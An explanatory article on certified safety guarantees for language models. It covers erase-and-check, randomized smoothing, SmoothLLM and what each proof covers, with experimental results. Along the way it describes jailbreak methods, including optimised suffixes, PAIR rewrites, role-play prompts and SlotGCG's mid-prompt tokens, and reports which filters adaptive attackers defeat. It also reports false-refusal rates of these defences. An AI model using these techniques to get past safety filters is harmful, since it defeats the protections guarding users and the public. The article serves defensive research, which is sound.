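# Certifying and verifying the safety of large language models

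## What a safety guarantee for a language model says

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do coding assistants and many customer-service systems. Developers check the safety of these models mostly by sending them harmful requests, counting the refusals and publishing a score. A smaller line of research aims to produce certificates. A certificate is a guarantee that a stated property holds for a stated model or system, over stated inputs and under stated assumptions. Some certificates rest on a mathematical proof and others on statistics. They often cover much less than the word "safe" suggests.

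### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. A Claude token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model's input is called the prompt. In a product, the prompt usually includes both the user's message and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the operator places before that message.

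Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end marker comes up or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $s = t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

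$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a method for computing what a model can output, treats a model as a probability distribution that gives each possible response $s$ to a prompt $p$ a probability $\mu_p(s)$. Whether a prompt is dangerous then depends on the total probability of its harmful responses, the sum of $\mu_p(s)$ over all of them. Even a small total can matter. If it is 0.1%, a tester who draws 100 responses has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones, but a service that receives the prompt a million times will produce roughly a thousand harmful responses.

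The operator can also change the distribution by adjusting the sampling temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, these become about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5, and 75% and 25% at temperature 2. A limit computed at temperature 1 may not hold for a service that runs at another temperature.

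Developers pretrain a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank sample answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they ranked higher. Safety training uses such methods to make the model refuse harmful requests. It lowers the probability of harmful responses, but no step sets that probability to zero. Many services therefore add a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt or an output as harmful or safe and blocks what it labels harmful. A false refusal occurs when a filter or a model rejects a harmless request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse.

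### Why passed tests were not enough

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the work with an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens, called a suffix, to append to a harmful request. According to *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on models such as GPT-3.5 whose internals the attackers could not see. The suffixes looked like gibberish, so defenders built filters to detect gibberish. Other researchers then automatically generated suffixes that read like ordinary text, and these passed the filters.

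Safeguards are much stronger now, but the evidence for them is still mostly of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter system against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers), nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning here a single strategy that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. An intermediate version had passed a similar test, in which 569,000 queries turned up no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme still found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

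*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. It puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, if one exists, above $14,000, but adds, "That is not a certificate of safety." The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the best safeguards take far more expert effort to beat than earlier ones did, but that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried.

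A filter can also score well on tests and still have gaps that no attacker has looked for. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three filters for toxic text that did well on ordinary test measures. They then took the lists of numbers that each filter computes from known harmful prompts just before classifying them, drew boxes around these points, and calculated exactly which point in each box the filter would rate least harmful. For all three filters, and in every configuration they tried, the boxes contained points that the filter would pass as harmless. It is unclear whether any real prompt lands on such a point, because the method cannot turn a point back into text.

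### Where certificates come from

Engineers have long used formal verification on chips and computer programs. It is stronger than testing because it proves mathematically that a design meets a specification. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this in the classic notation $M \models P$, meaning that the object $M$ satisfies the property $P$. If the object interacts with its surroundings, the engineer also writes down a model $E$ of the environment to make the assumptions explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the same three elements as inputs to a procedure that outputs yes or no. Some tools also provide a proof when the output is yes.

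A well-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Its developers proved that the code does what a formal specification requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on this proof, including that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

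AI fits this scheme less well. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that conventional software runs on a fixed and known machine model, whereas designers of AI systems only partly know the environment. The property is also hard to specify, because nobody has a formula for "harmful".

Research on image classifiers avoided both difficulties by seeking a more limited guarantee. Tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, and attackers kept breaking defences that were supported only by tests. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines a certified defence as one that proves that no change within a set size can alter the label. A failed attack may make a network look more robust than it is, while a proof gives a size of change that the network certainly withstands, usually smaller than the real limit. A failed proof is therefore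 weak evidence of danger, because the method may be too loose to certify a robust network. Some methods can always determine whether a network withstands changes of a given size, but the problem is NP-complete, and these methods do not scale to networks of ordinary size.

Limiting attackers to small changes made sense for images, where an attacker wants the alteration to go unnoticed. Someone writing a jailbreak doesn't need to hide the change and can add a suffix longer than the request itself. Researchers working on language models therefore had to choose new threat models, which are the sets of changes or actions an attacker is assumed to be able to make.

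### Five questions for any certificate

A safety certificate may cover the weights (the numbers fixed by training), a safety filter, or the whole system, including its system prompt and tools. Test scores also vary in what they cover. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tested closed models through their developers' own services but ran downloadable models locally without any filter, so the scores describe the system for closed models and only the weights for downloadable ones. This matches how an attacker would reach each model, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. A certificate about a filter gives no assurance about such a copy.

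A safety guarantee concerns a particular property of a model's outputs, and a judge decides whether an output has that property. The judge, which papers also call an oracle, is a program, model or person that labels outputs harmful or harmless. Wadhwa and colleagues use the judges of existing benchmarks. For toxicity, they use a classifier called Detoxify with a cut-off score of 0.5, so a "non-toxic" response in their results is one that Detoxify scored below 0.5 throughout. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the proof doesn't cover it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies the judge itself by limiting how often its labels differ from reference labels, which someone or something must still supply.

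The inputs a guarantee covers matter just as much. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a defined set, including unlikely inputs and those chosen by a skilled attacker. A distributional guarantee concerns the failure rate on inputs drawn at random from a defined probability distribution. Neither implies the other. A filter can still catch every harmful request it recognises when any suffix of up to 20 tokens is added, yet miss a third of the harmful requests that people actually send. Conversely, a system that fails once in a million ordinary conversations can fail every time for a user who knows the right prompt.

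Safety claims differ in strength. An estimate is a best guess, and the true value may lie on either side of it. A sound bound is a limit that the true value provably does not cross. Suppose a verifier adds up the probabilities of the most likely responses to a prompt and finds that harmless ones account for 97%, harmful ones for 0.2%, and the remaining 2.8% is unexplored. The chance of a harmful response is then certain to lie between 0.2% and 3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to provide bounds of this type on the probability of harmful output from a fixed prompt. Other bounds, such as the risk limit in *C-SafeGen* (2026), hold only at a confidence level, written $1-\delta$, which is how often the procedure yields a true statement over repeated samples. At 95% confidence, about one sample in twenty may produce a false bound, and there is no way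 to tell which one. Confidence levels can apply to worst-case claims as well as distributional ones. Li and colleagues also count methods that prove a worst-case property by random sampling, with a small fixed chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying an input that is not robust.

Finally, a safety guarantee depends on certain conditions staying true. The certificate from Lamb and colleagues holds as long as the monitored model's weights, the way it samples tokens, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. In a commercial product, few of these stay the same for long. The distribution of prompts is the hardest to track, because users change it without telling anyone. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used for testing or calibration and those the model receives in use.

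### One chatbot, four claims

Imagine a phone company whose chatbot consists of a language model, a system prompt, a safety filter and a program that pays refunds.

The company might hire testers who attack the chatbot for 200 hours and never get it to give instructions for fraud. The whole system has then passed a test that covers the attacks those testers tried.

If analysts draw a random sample of 1,000 of a model's conversations from last month, and a judge finds no harmful reply in any of them, the analysts can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such conversations contain one. At 100,000 conversations a month, almost 300 could still be harmful. The bound also doesn't apply to conversations with an attacker, whose prompts do not resemble last month's.

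A third team proves that the filter will still flag any request it flags today, whatever 20 tokens someone appends to it. Kumar and colleagues get this kind of certificate by running the filter on shortened versions of the prompt. The guarantee covers suffixes that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover harmful requests in new wording that the filter fails to flag even without a suffix, or anything the model itself writes.

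Finally, the engineers prove from the refund program's code that the program rejects any payment above $50. That limit holds even if someone completely jailbreaks the chatbot, but the chatbot may still insult the customer.

The company could claim "our assistant is safe" based on any one of these. To stop theft, I would rather have the refund limit than the other three combined, but it does nothing to prevent the harm the testers were looking for.

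### Before, during and after deployment

Wadhwa and colleagues sort guarantees by when they apply. Developers can build safety in through design or training, which sometimes reduces capability. They can verify the finished weights before release, or they can filter and constrain outputs while the model is in service. Of the three approaches, only verification neither alters the model nor depends on a filter staying in place. If the operator retunes the model or rewrites the system prompt after release, the earlier certificate doesn't cover the changed system, and someone has to recompute it.

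| Kind of evidence | What it is a claim about | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or red-team result | The prompts that testers tried on one version of a system | Observation |
| Proof over altered prompts | A decision on every change to a prompt that the threat model allows | Worst-case; certain or at a confidence level |
| Direct computation | One model's chance of a harmful response to one prompt | Sound bound |
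| Bound from random testing | The share of failures in the distribution that supplied the tests | At a confidence level |
| Rare-event estimate | The frequency of failures too rare to show up in tests | Estimate, by extrapolation |
| Calibrated error control | The error rate of a filter or procedure on data like the calibration data | On average or at a confidence level |
| Provable system design | What the software around the model permits, whatever the model outputs | Certain, if the proof's assumptions hold |
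| Impossibility proof | What no method of a given kind can achieve | Certain, within its definitions |
| Safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence) | The acceptable safety of one system in one setting | Depends on every step of the argument |
| Outside verification | Whether a developer's evidence is genuine and concerns the model in service | Depends on the verifier's access |

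## Proof by checking every shortened version of a prompt

The phone company's guarantee about 20 appended tokens comes from erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2023. The method is a wrapper around an ordinary safety filter. It deletes tokens from the incoming prompt in every way required by the threat model, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. The proof is a few lines long and doesn't involve the language model behind the filter.

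### Text added at the end

Suppose a filter flags "Write a phishing email", but an attacker discovers that it passes "Write a phishing email lamp thirteen ochre". Count each word as one token, and let the wrapper delete up to five tokens from the end. The filter then runs on six texts:

1. Write a phishing email lamp thirteen ochre
2. Write a phishing email lamp thirteen
3. Write a phishing email lamp
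4. Write a phishing email
5. Write a phishing
6. Write a

Text 4 is the original request. The filter flags it, so the wrapper blocks the prompt. The attacker gains nothing by choosing three other words, because text 4 would stay the same.

To state this generally, let $P$ be a harmful request, $\alpha$ a suffix of $|\alpha|$ tokens, and $d$ the largest number of tokens the wrapper deletes. Write 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". For requests drawn from any distribution or dataset $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests, the theorem is:

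$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d$$

In words, the share of attacked requests that the wrapper blocks is at least the share of plain requests that the filter flags. Since $|\alpha| \le d$, one of the deletions removes exactly the suffix from $P+\alpha$ and leaves $P$. So if the filter flags $P$, the wrapper blocks $P+\alpha$. Averaging over all requests gives the theorem. The argument applies to each request separately, so the attacker may choose a different suffix for each one. Some filters are language models and don't always give the same answer for the same prompt. For these, the wrapper is at least as likely to block $P+\alpha$ as the filter is to flag $P$.

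The developer can compute this certificate without running any attacks, because the certified rate is the share of plain harmful requests that the filter catches. The filter can be quite fragile on its own. When Kumar and colleagues attacked one of their filters with the suffix-search algorithm of Zou and colleagues, 12 added tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. Inside the wrapper, the same filter had a certified rate of 100% on the test requests.

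The guarantee covers harmful prompts but doesn't ensure that harmless ones will pass. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to disguise their own harmless prompts as harmful ones. Leaving harmless prompts out of the guarantee makes the certificate stronger. Randomized smoothing, which averages a decision over random changes to the input, normally uses a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that with a majority vote over the same shortened versions, no certificate could cover a suffix longer than half of $d$.

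### Text inserted elsewhere

An attacker may also put the extra tokens in the middle of a request. If they form one block, the wrapper has to delete every possible run of up to $d$ neighbouring tokens. If the attacker scatters them, it has to delete every possible set of up to $d$ tokens. The proof doesn't change, since one of the deletions still restores the original request, but the number of filter runs does. For a prompt of $n$ tokens it grows as follows:

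| Where the attacker adds up to $d$ tokens | Filter runs | With $n=100$, $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d+1$ | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | $1 + nd - d(d-1)/2$ | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}$ | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

A computer that ran the filter a million times a second would need about 22 million years to check the scattered case. Even checking for two separate blocks of up to 20 tokens each would take more than a million runs. The scattered case includes the other two, so it gives the broadest guarantee, but it is practical only for a handful of tokens.

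### The 2023 results

Kumar and colleagues built two filters. The first was Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they fine-tuned as a classifier. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a list of 520 that Zou and colleagues had written for their attacks.

Llama 2's certified rate is 92%, the share of the 520 requests that it flagged. Its answers vary from run to run, so this figure is an estimate from 60,000 samples, accurate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. DistilBERT flagged all 120 AdvBench requests that Kumar and colleagues had held back from its training, which implies, at 95% confidence, that it catches more than 97.5% of such requests.

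To measure false refusals, the researchers had ChatGPT write 520 harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens deleted from the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of them, and the DistilBERT version passed 98% of its 120 test prompts. When the check deleted blocks of tokens from anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT still passed 98.3% and took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one A100 graphics processor. Llama 2 could handle blocks of only 12 tokens before its accuracy and speed fell sharply. For scattered tokens, DistilBERT's time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

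These prompts were very easy. The harmless ones asked about things like solar energy or the life of Marie Curie, and the harmful ones asked bluntly for help with bombs or fraud. They were also short, averaging about 14 to 16 tokens. That probably explains why the time for block deletions hardly rose when the limit went from 10 tokens to 30, because most prompts had no more tokens to delete. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens missing, compared with about 1.27 billion for a 100-token prompt.

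In later measurements, the delay was manageable for suffixes but not negligible. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a faster defence, reports that a form of erase-and-check with 20 variations per query added 4.2 seconds when it ran them one after another and 0.88 seconds when it ran them as a batch.

### How false refusals add up

Every extra filter run is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 and its errors on different versions are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ runs is then $1 - 0.999^m$. That is about 2% for 21 runs, 63% for 1,000 runs and 84% for the 1,811 runs that a block in a 100-token prompt requires. Keeping the chance at 2% over 1,811 runs would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one harmless text in 90,000.

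Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring versions share most of their words. A filter that is right about one is usually right about the next, so the total grows more slowly than the formula suggests. But deletion can also turn a harmless question into an alarming one. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill a" when its last three words are deleted. To prepare their filters for such fragments, Kumar and colleagues told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was too short or incomplete, and trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts.

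Erase-and-check can refuse far more harmless prompts when it uses other filters and the prompts are harder. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, compared 16 defences on XSTest, a test set that includes 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.0% of the harmless prompts without a defence and 46.8% with erase-and-check. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.8%. A single false-refusal rate for erase-and-check would therefore be misleading, because the rate depends so much on the model it is applied to.

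Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured how much erase-and-check reduces performance on ordinary tasks. They gave models 541 instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. The share that Qwen2.5-7B carried out correctly fell from 61.6% to 34.4%, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. Erase-and-check probably caused these drops by refusing harmless prompts, since the prompts it accepts reach the model unchanged.

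Any rule that blocks a prompt on a single alarm among many is prone to false alarms. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity at each token of a prompt. Flagging every prompt where the detector fired on at least one token caught 100% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 100% of the XSTest prompts.

### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses even without a suffix, which for Llama 2 were 8% of the AdvBench list. The 92% is therefore a worst-case figure over suffixes but only an average over requests.

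Rewording is the larger gap, because most jailbreaks written by people contain no plain request that deletion could restore. They may, for example, set up a role-play in which a chemist explains a recipe to stranded survivors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 prompts of this sort on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, 13.33% of the attempts succeeded. With erase-and-check, 13.16% succeeded, whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. At 50%, it removed 198 tokens on average, almost ten times the length in the original suffix tests.

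Other experiments found some protection beyond what the theorem guarantees, but they disagree about how much. PAIR, a common attack, uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target complies. In tests by Lin and colleagues, erase-and-check cut PAIR's success rate against the older model Vicuna from 98% to 6%. In tests by Mia and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded on 22% of 50 requests without a defence and 28% with erase-and-check, a difference of three requests that could easily be chance. Part of the protection that Lin and colleagues measured may come from erase-and-check blocking many requests whether or not they are harmful, as the drop in their instruction-following scores suggests.

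Mia and colleagues also tested suffixes from the algorithm of Zou and colleagues against Llama-3.1-8B. None succeeded, even without erase-and-check, so the wrapper added no protection against them on that model.

Attackers have also moved their tokens away from the end of the prompt. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered them. *SlotGCG* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the most vulnerable positions within a prompt. Against the suffix version of erase-and-check, it raised the standard algorithm's success rate from 0% to 52%. An attacker can also wrap text around both ends of a request. The public benchmark *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested erase-and-check with deletions of up to 20 tokens. An attack that combines a long handwritten template with an optimised suffix still succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna, 25% to Llama 2 and 10% to GPT-4. These results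 don't contradict the theorem, because the prompts lie outside its threat model.

The certificate also does not limit what the model writes, which matters more when the model acts as an agent, planning steps and using tools. Mia and colleagues attacked such an agent with TRACE, a method that breaks a harmful task into smaller steps. Erase-and-check reduced the rate of harmful final answers from 11.5% to 1.9%, but reduced the rate of unsafe planning only from 91.5% to 89.6%. They also point out that checking the user's first message misses hostile text that arrives later, such as in a web page or another agent's message.

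### Faster versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues proposed three ways to avoid the exhaustive search and tested all three with the DistilBERT filter on AdvBench requests ending in optimised suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

RandEC checks only a random sample of the shortened versions. With a 30% sample, it caught more than 90% of the attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds each. The proof no longer holds because it depends on checking one particular version, the original request, which the sample may leave out. The only provable guarantee is a 30% chance that the sample includes it. The measured detection rate was much higher, presumably because the filter also flagged many versions with a few junk tokens left over or a few of the request's own tokens missing. An attacker could look for suffixes that stop the filter from flagging those versions too.

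GreedyEC deletes one token at a time, always choosing the deletion that most increases the filter's score for "harmful". After nine deletions, it caught over 94% of the attacked requests, in under 0.06 seconds, and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. It works wherever the added tokens are in the prompt. But nine deletions cannot remove all of a 20-token suffix, and because GreedyEC uses the filter's scores to choose deletions, a suffix that distorts those scores can make it delete the wrong tokens.

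GradEC represents each choice to keep or erase as a value between the two. It adjusts all the values together using the filter's gradients, which indicate how small changes in the input would alter the filter's score. It caught 76% after 100 rounds, in under 0.4 seconds. The search can miss the combination of deletions that restores the request and stop at one that the filter passes.

The suffixes in these tests were optimised to fool the bare filter, not the faster procedures. The detection rates are empirical, and a suffix designed against RandEC or GreedyEC could lower them. The full procedure's proof covers every suffix within its length limit, even if the attacker knows exactly how the procedure works.

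## Proof by averaging over random changes to a prompt

The proof for erase-and-check covers only attacks that add tokens, because deleting tokens can't restore a request if the attacker has replaced words inside it. Randomized smoothing covers replaced tokens. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the safety filter on each copy, and blocks the prompt if the average score is high enough. Replacing a few tokens can change the average by only a limited amount, whichever tokens the attacker picks.

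### The basic bound

Suppose the defender masks (hides) each token independently with probability $\beta$. The filter scores each masked copy from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and $p$ is the average score over all possible masks.

Now an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. Apply the same random mask to the original prompt and to the attacked one. With probability $\beta^d$ the mask hides all $d$ replaced tokens. The two masked texts are then identical, so they get the same score. Otherwise at least one replaced token is visible, and in the worst case the score drops from 1 to 0. This gives

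$$p_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; p - (1-\beta^d)$$

The attacked prompt is certain to be blocked as long as the right-hand side is no lower than the blocking threshold. With $\beta = 0.9$, $p = 0.95$ and a threshold of 0.5, the numbers are:

| Replaced tokens $d$ | Chance that all are masked | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.606 |
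| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 |

The certified radius, the largest number of changed tokens for which the guarantee still holds, is 5. The argument does not depend on how the filter works, so it applies to any filter.

Reaching $p = 0.95$ is hard with so much masking, though. If a request has 14 tokens, about 23% of its masked copies are blank, so the average can reach 0.95 only if the filter flags blank text as harmful. Masking fewer tokens makes the filter's task easier but weakens the bound. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a filter that flags every copy has a guaranteed score of only 0.1 after one replaced token and 0.01 after two.

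A 100-token prompt has $2^{100}$ possible masks, so the defender estimates $p$ from a random sample and puts a lower confidence limit for $p$ into the formula. The certificate then holds at that confidence level. It covers only token replacements, because inserting or deleting a token shifts everything after it and the two masked texts no longer match.

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) applies masking to language models that act as classifiers. An attacker may replace up to a fixed share of the words with any other words. The method is called self-denoising because the language model itself fills in the masked words before classifying the completed text. The proof still holds with this added step because the model receives only the masked text.

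### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas published in 2023, applies the idea to the chatbot itself. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and generates a response to every copy. A judge labels the responses, and the user receives one with the majority label. According to Pratap and colleagues, changing 10% of the characters reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes to below 1% in the original tests. The method required $N$ times the computation and made answers to ordinary prompts somewhat worse.

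SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attacker's suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one random copy defeats the attack. Under the assumption, $\alpha$ is at least the chance that $k$ or more of the random changes fall inside the suffix. The chance that at least half of the copies defeat the attack is then

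$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

The basic bound assumes only a limit on how many tokens the attacker changes, while this certificate also assumes that the attack is fragile. Read literally, the definition of fragility even rules out a second, quite different suffix of the same length that works on the same request.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly but did not reach zero. One curve they fitted for Llama 2 is $0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable", which says that among copies with at least $k$ changed suffix characters, a share of at most $\varepsilon$ still jailbreak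 the model.

The worked example is a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the fitted curve gives $k = 6$. About 98% of copies have six or more changes inside the suffix, so $\alpha$ is at least about $0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.93$. With ten copies, the formula gives a success probability above 99.9%, which exceeds the 95% that the imagined customer asked for.

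That figure is only as reliable as $\varepsilon$, which comes from suffixes that existing attacks produced. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker cannot adapt the suffix to the random changes. An attacker who selected suffixes that survive character noise would get a different curve. The result is therefore a forecast of how SmoothLLM handles familiar attacks and does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

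### The best bound that one number allows

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask how far the average score could fall if the defender knows only $p$ about the filter. They make no assumption about fragile attacks.

They treat the question as a knapsack problem, the classic puzzle of choosing which items to pack. Every possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt turns into that text, and its value is the probability that the attacked prompt does. The texts that the filter flags must have a total weight of $p$. Their total value is the attacked prompt's average score, so the worst possible filter is the one that makes this value smallest. It flags texts in order of value per unit of weight, lowest first, until their total weight reaches $p$.

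Masking produces only two kinds of item. Texts in which a changed position is visible have zero value, since the attacked prompt cannot produce them, and their total weight is $1-\beta^d$. Texts in which every changed position is masked have a value equal to their weight. The worst filter takes all the zero-value texts first, which leaves a value of $p-(1-\beta^d)$. This is the same as the basic bound, so nobody can improve on that bound without knowing more about the filter.

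Chen and colleagues also analyse noise that replaces tokens with random ones. For the same $p$ and the noise levels they use, the bound is never weaker than with masking, but the difference is small when the vocabulary is large. At a noise level of 0.25 and $p \approx 0.938$, the radius is 2 instead of 1.

The experiments used ordinary chat models as detectors, instructed to label requests safe or unsafe, and smoothed them on 50 requests from AdvBench. Each request needed a million noisy copies, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. With random replacement at a noise level of 0.1, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for GPT-4o, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna. The 99% confidence level of these certificates applies to each request separately.

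The average radius for Llama-3-8B rises to 6.41 in what Chen and colleagues call the suffix setting. The defender appends 20 copies of a padding string, then applies noise at a level of 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens of the request. The attacker may replace tokens only in that noisy region. AdvBench requests are short, so the detector usually sees most of the request intact, which probably explains much of the larger radius. This radius counts replacements within the noisy region and doesn't mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

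### Why the threshold is so low

All these radii rely on a blocking threshold of 0.000046. The threshold is this low because, under the basic bound with a noise level of 0.1, replacing two tokens can lower the guaranteed score to 0.01 or less, so a threshold of 0.5 would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues found that the average radius across six detector configurations fell from about 1.6 to about 0.8 or 0.9 when the threshold was raised to 0.01, and to zero at 0.1.

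This also explains why the certificate covers a detector and not the chatbot's answers. A guarantee that an answer is at least 1% likely to be harmless would be worthless, but a detector score of 1% can be enough to block a prompt if harmless prompts score much lower.

To choose the threshold, Chen and colleagues ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set and saw no alarms. At 99% confidence, the true alarm rate on noisy copies of any one of these prompts is below 0.000046. This doesn't measure the false-refusal rate on new prompts, because the threshold was chosen using these same ones.

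Using the low threshold in a live service would take a lot of computation. For a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold, the detector raises an alarm on about one in 22,000 copies, so the service would have to run the detector about 100,000 times to have a 99% chance of seeing one alarm. The method would then be close to erase-and-check, which blocks a prompt on any alarm, but it would need far more runs.

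A much larger radius wouldn't necessarily be better. Changing one word turns "Write a phishing email" into "Write a birthday email", so a detector with a certified radius of 1 on the phishing request would have to block the birthday request too. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens that carries the harmful meaning in each AdvBench request. By their count, a detector that classified every variant correctly could have an average radius of at most 2.12. GPT-4o's average of 2.02 is close to this limit. In these experiments, a separate model tried to repair each noisy text before the detector classified it. When GPT-4o replaced the repair model for the Llama-3-8B detector, with masking as the noise, the detector's average radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76, above the limit. If the annotations are right, that detector is certain to block some prompts that are no longer harmful.

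For longer prompts, the certified radius falls well short of the ceiling. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the ceiling rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement reached only 6.62. Noise that is equally likely to change any token destroys important words as often as unimportant ones.

### Attack tests and proofs leave a wide gap

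Chen and colleagues also attacked a range of defences with suffixes of 20 tokens. In one test the attacker had no access to the defence. In a harder one the attacker had full access to both the model and its defence. For Llama-2-7B, the share of 50 harmful requests that the system refused was:

| Defence | Attacker without access to the defence | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 70% | 0% |
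| Example refusals in the prompt | 94% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Optimised safety text in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Random masking | 100% | 88% |
| Random replacement | 100% | 86% |

The first four defences are deterministic, so they treat the same prompt the same way every time. On Vicuna and Llama-3-8B, all four fell to 0% against the attacker with full access. Few real attackers have that much access, so these defences may still be useful. However, a score of 100% in the easier test did not predict how a defence would perform in the harder one.

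Random masking and replacement look much safer, but Chen and colleagues don't trust the measurements. Random changes make it hard for an automated attack to tell whether it is getting closer to success, so it may fail even where successful suffixes exist. For example, their masked detector labels a question about making a bomb as safe once the words "do not answer this question" follow it. The true worst case for 20-token suffixes is therefore probably far below the measured 80% to 88%.

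The proofs cover only about two replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt, or six in the padded region. Little is known about what happens between those limits and 20 tokens. The two sets of results also measure different things, since the proofs concern a detector's decision, while the attack tests count refusals by searching responses for standard phrases.

### Newer certificates

Smoothing can also cover a model's answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to label each answer, for example as harmful or harmless, and takes a vote over the labels. If the judge's error rate has a known limit, one can calculate how many samples a given radius requires. That limit must also hold for answers to attacked prompts, and those answers may look quite different from the ones used to check the judge.

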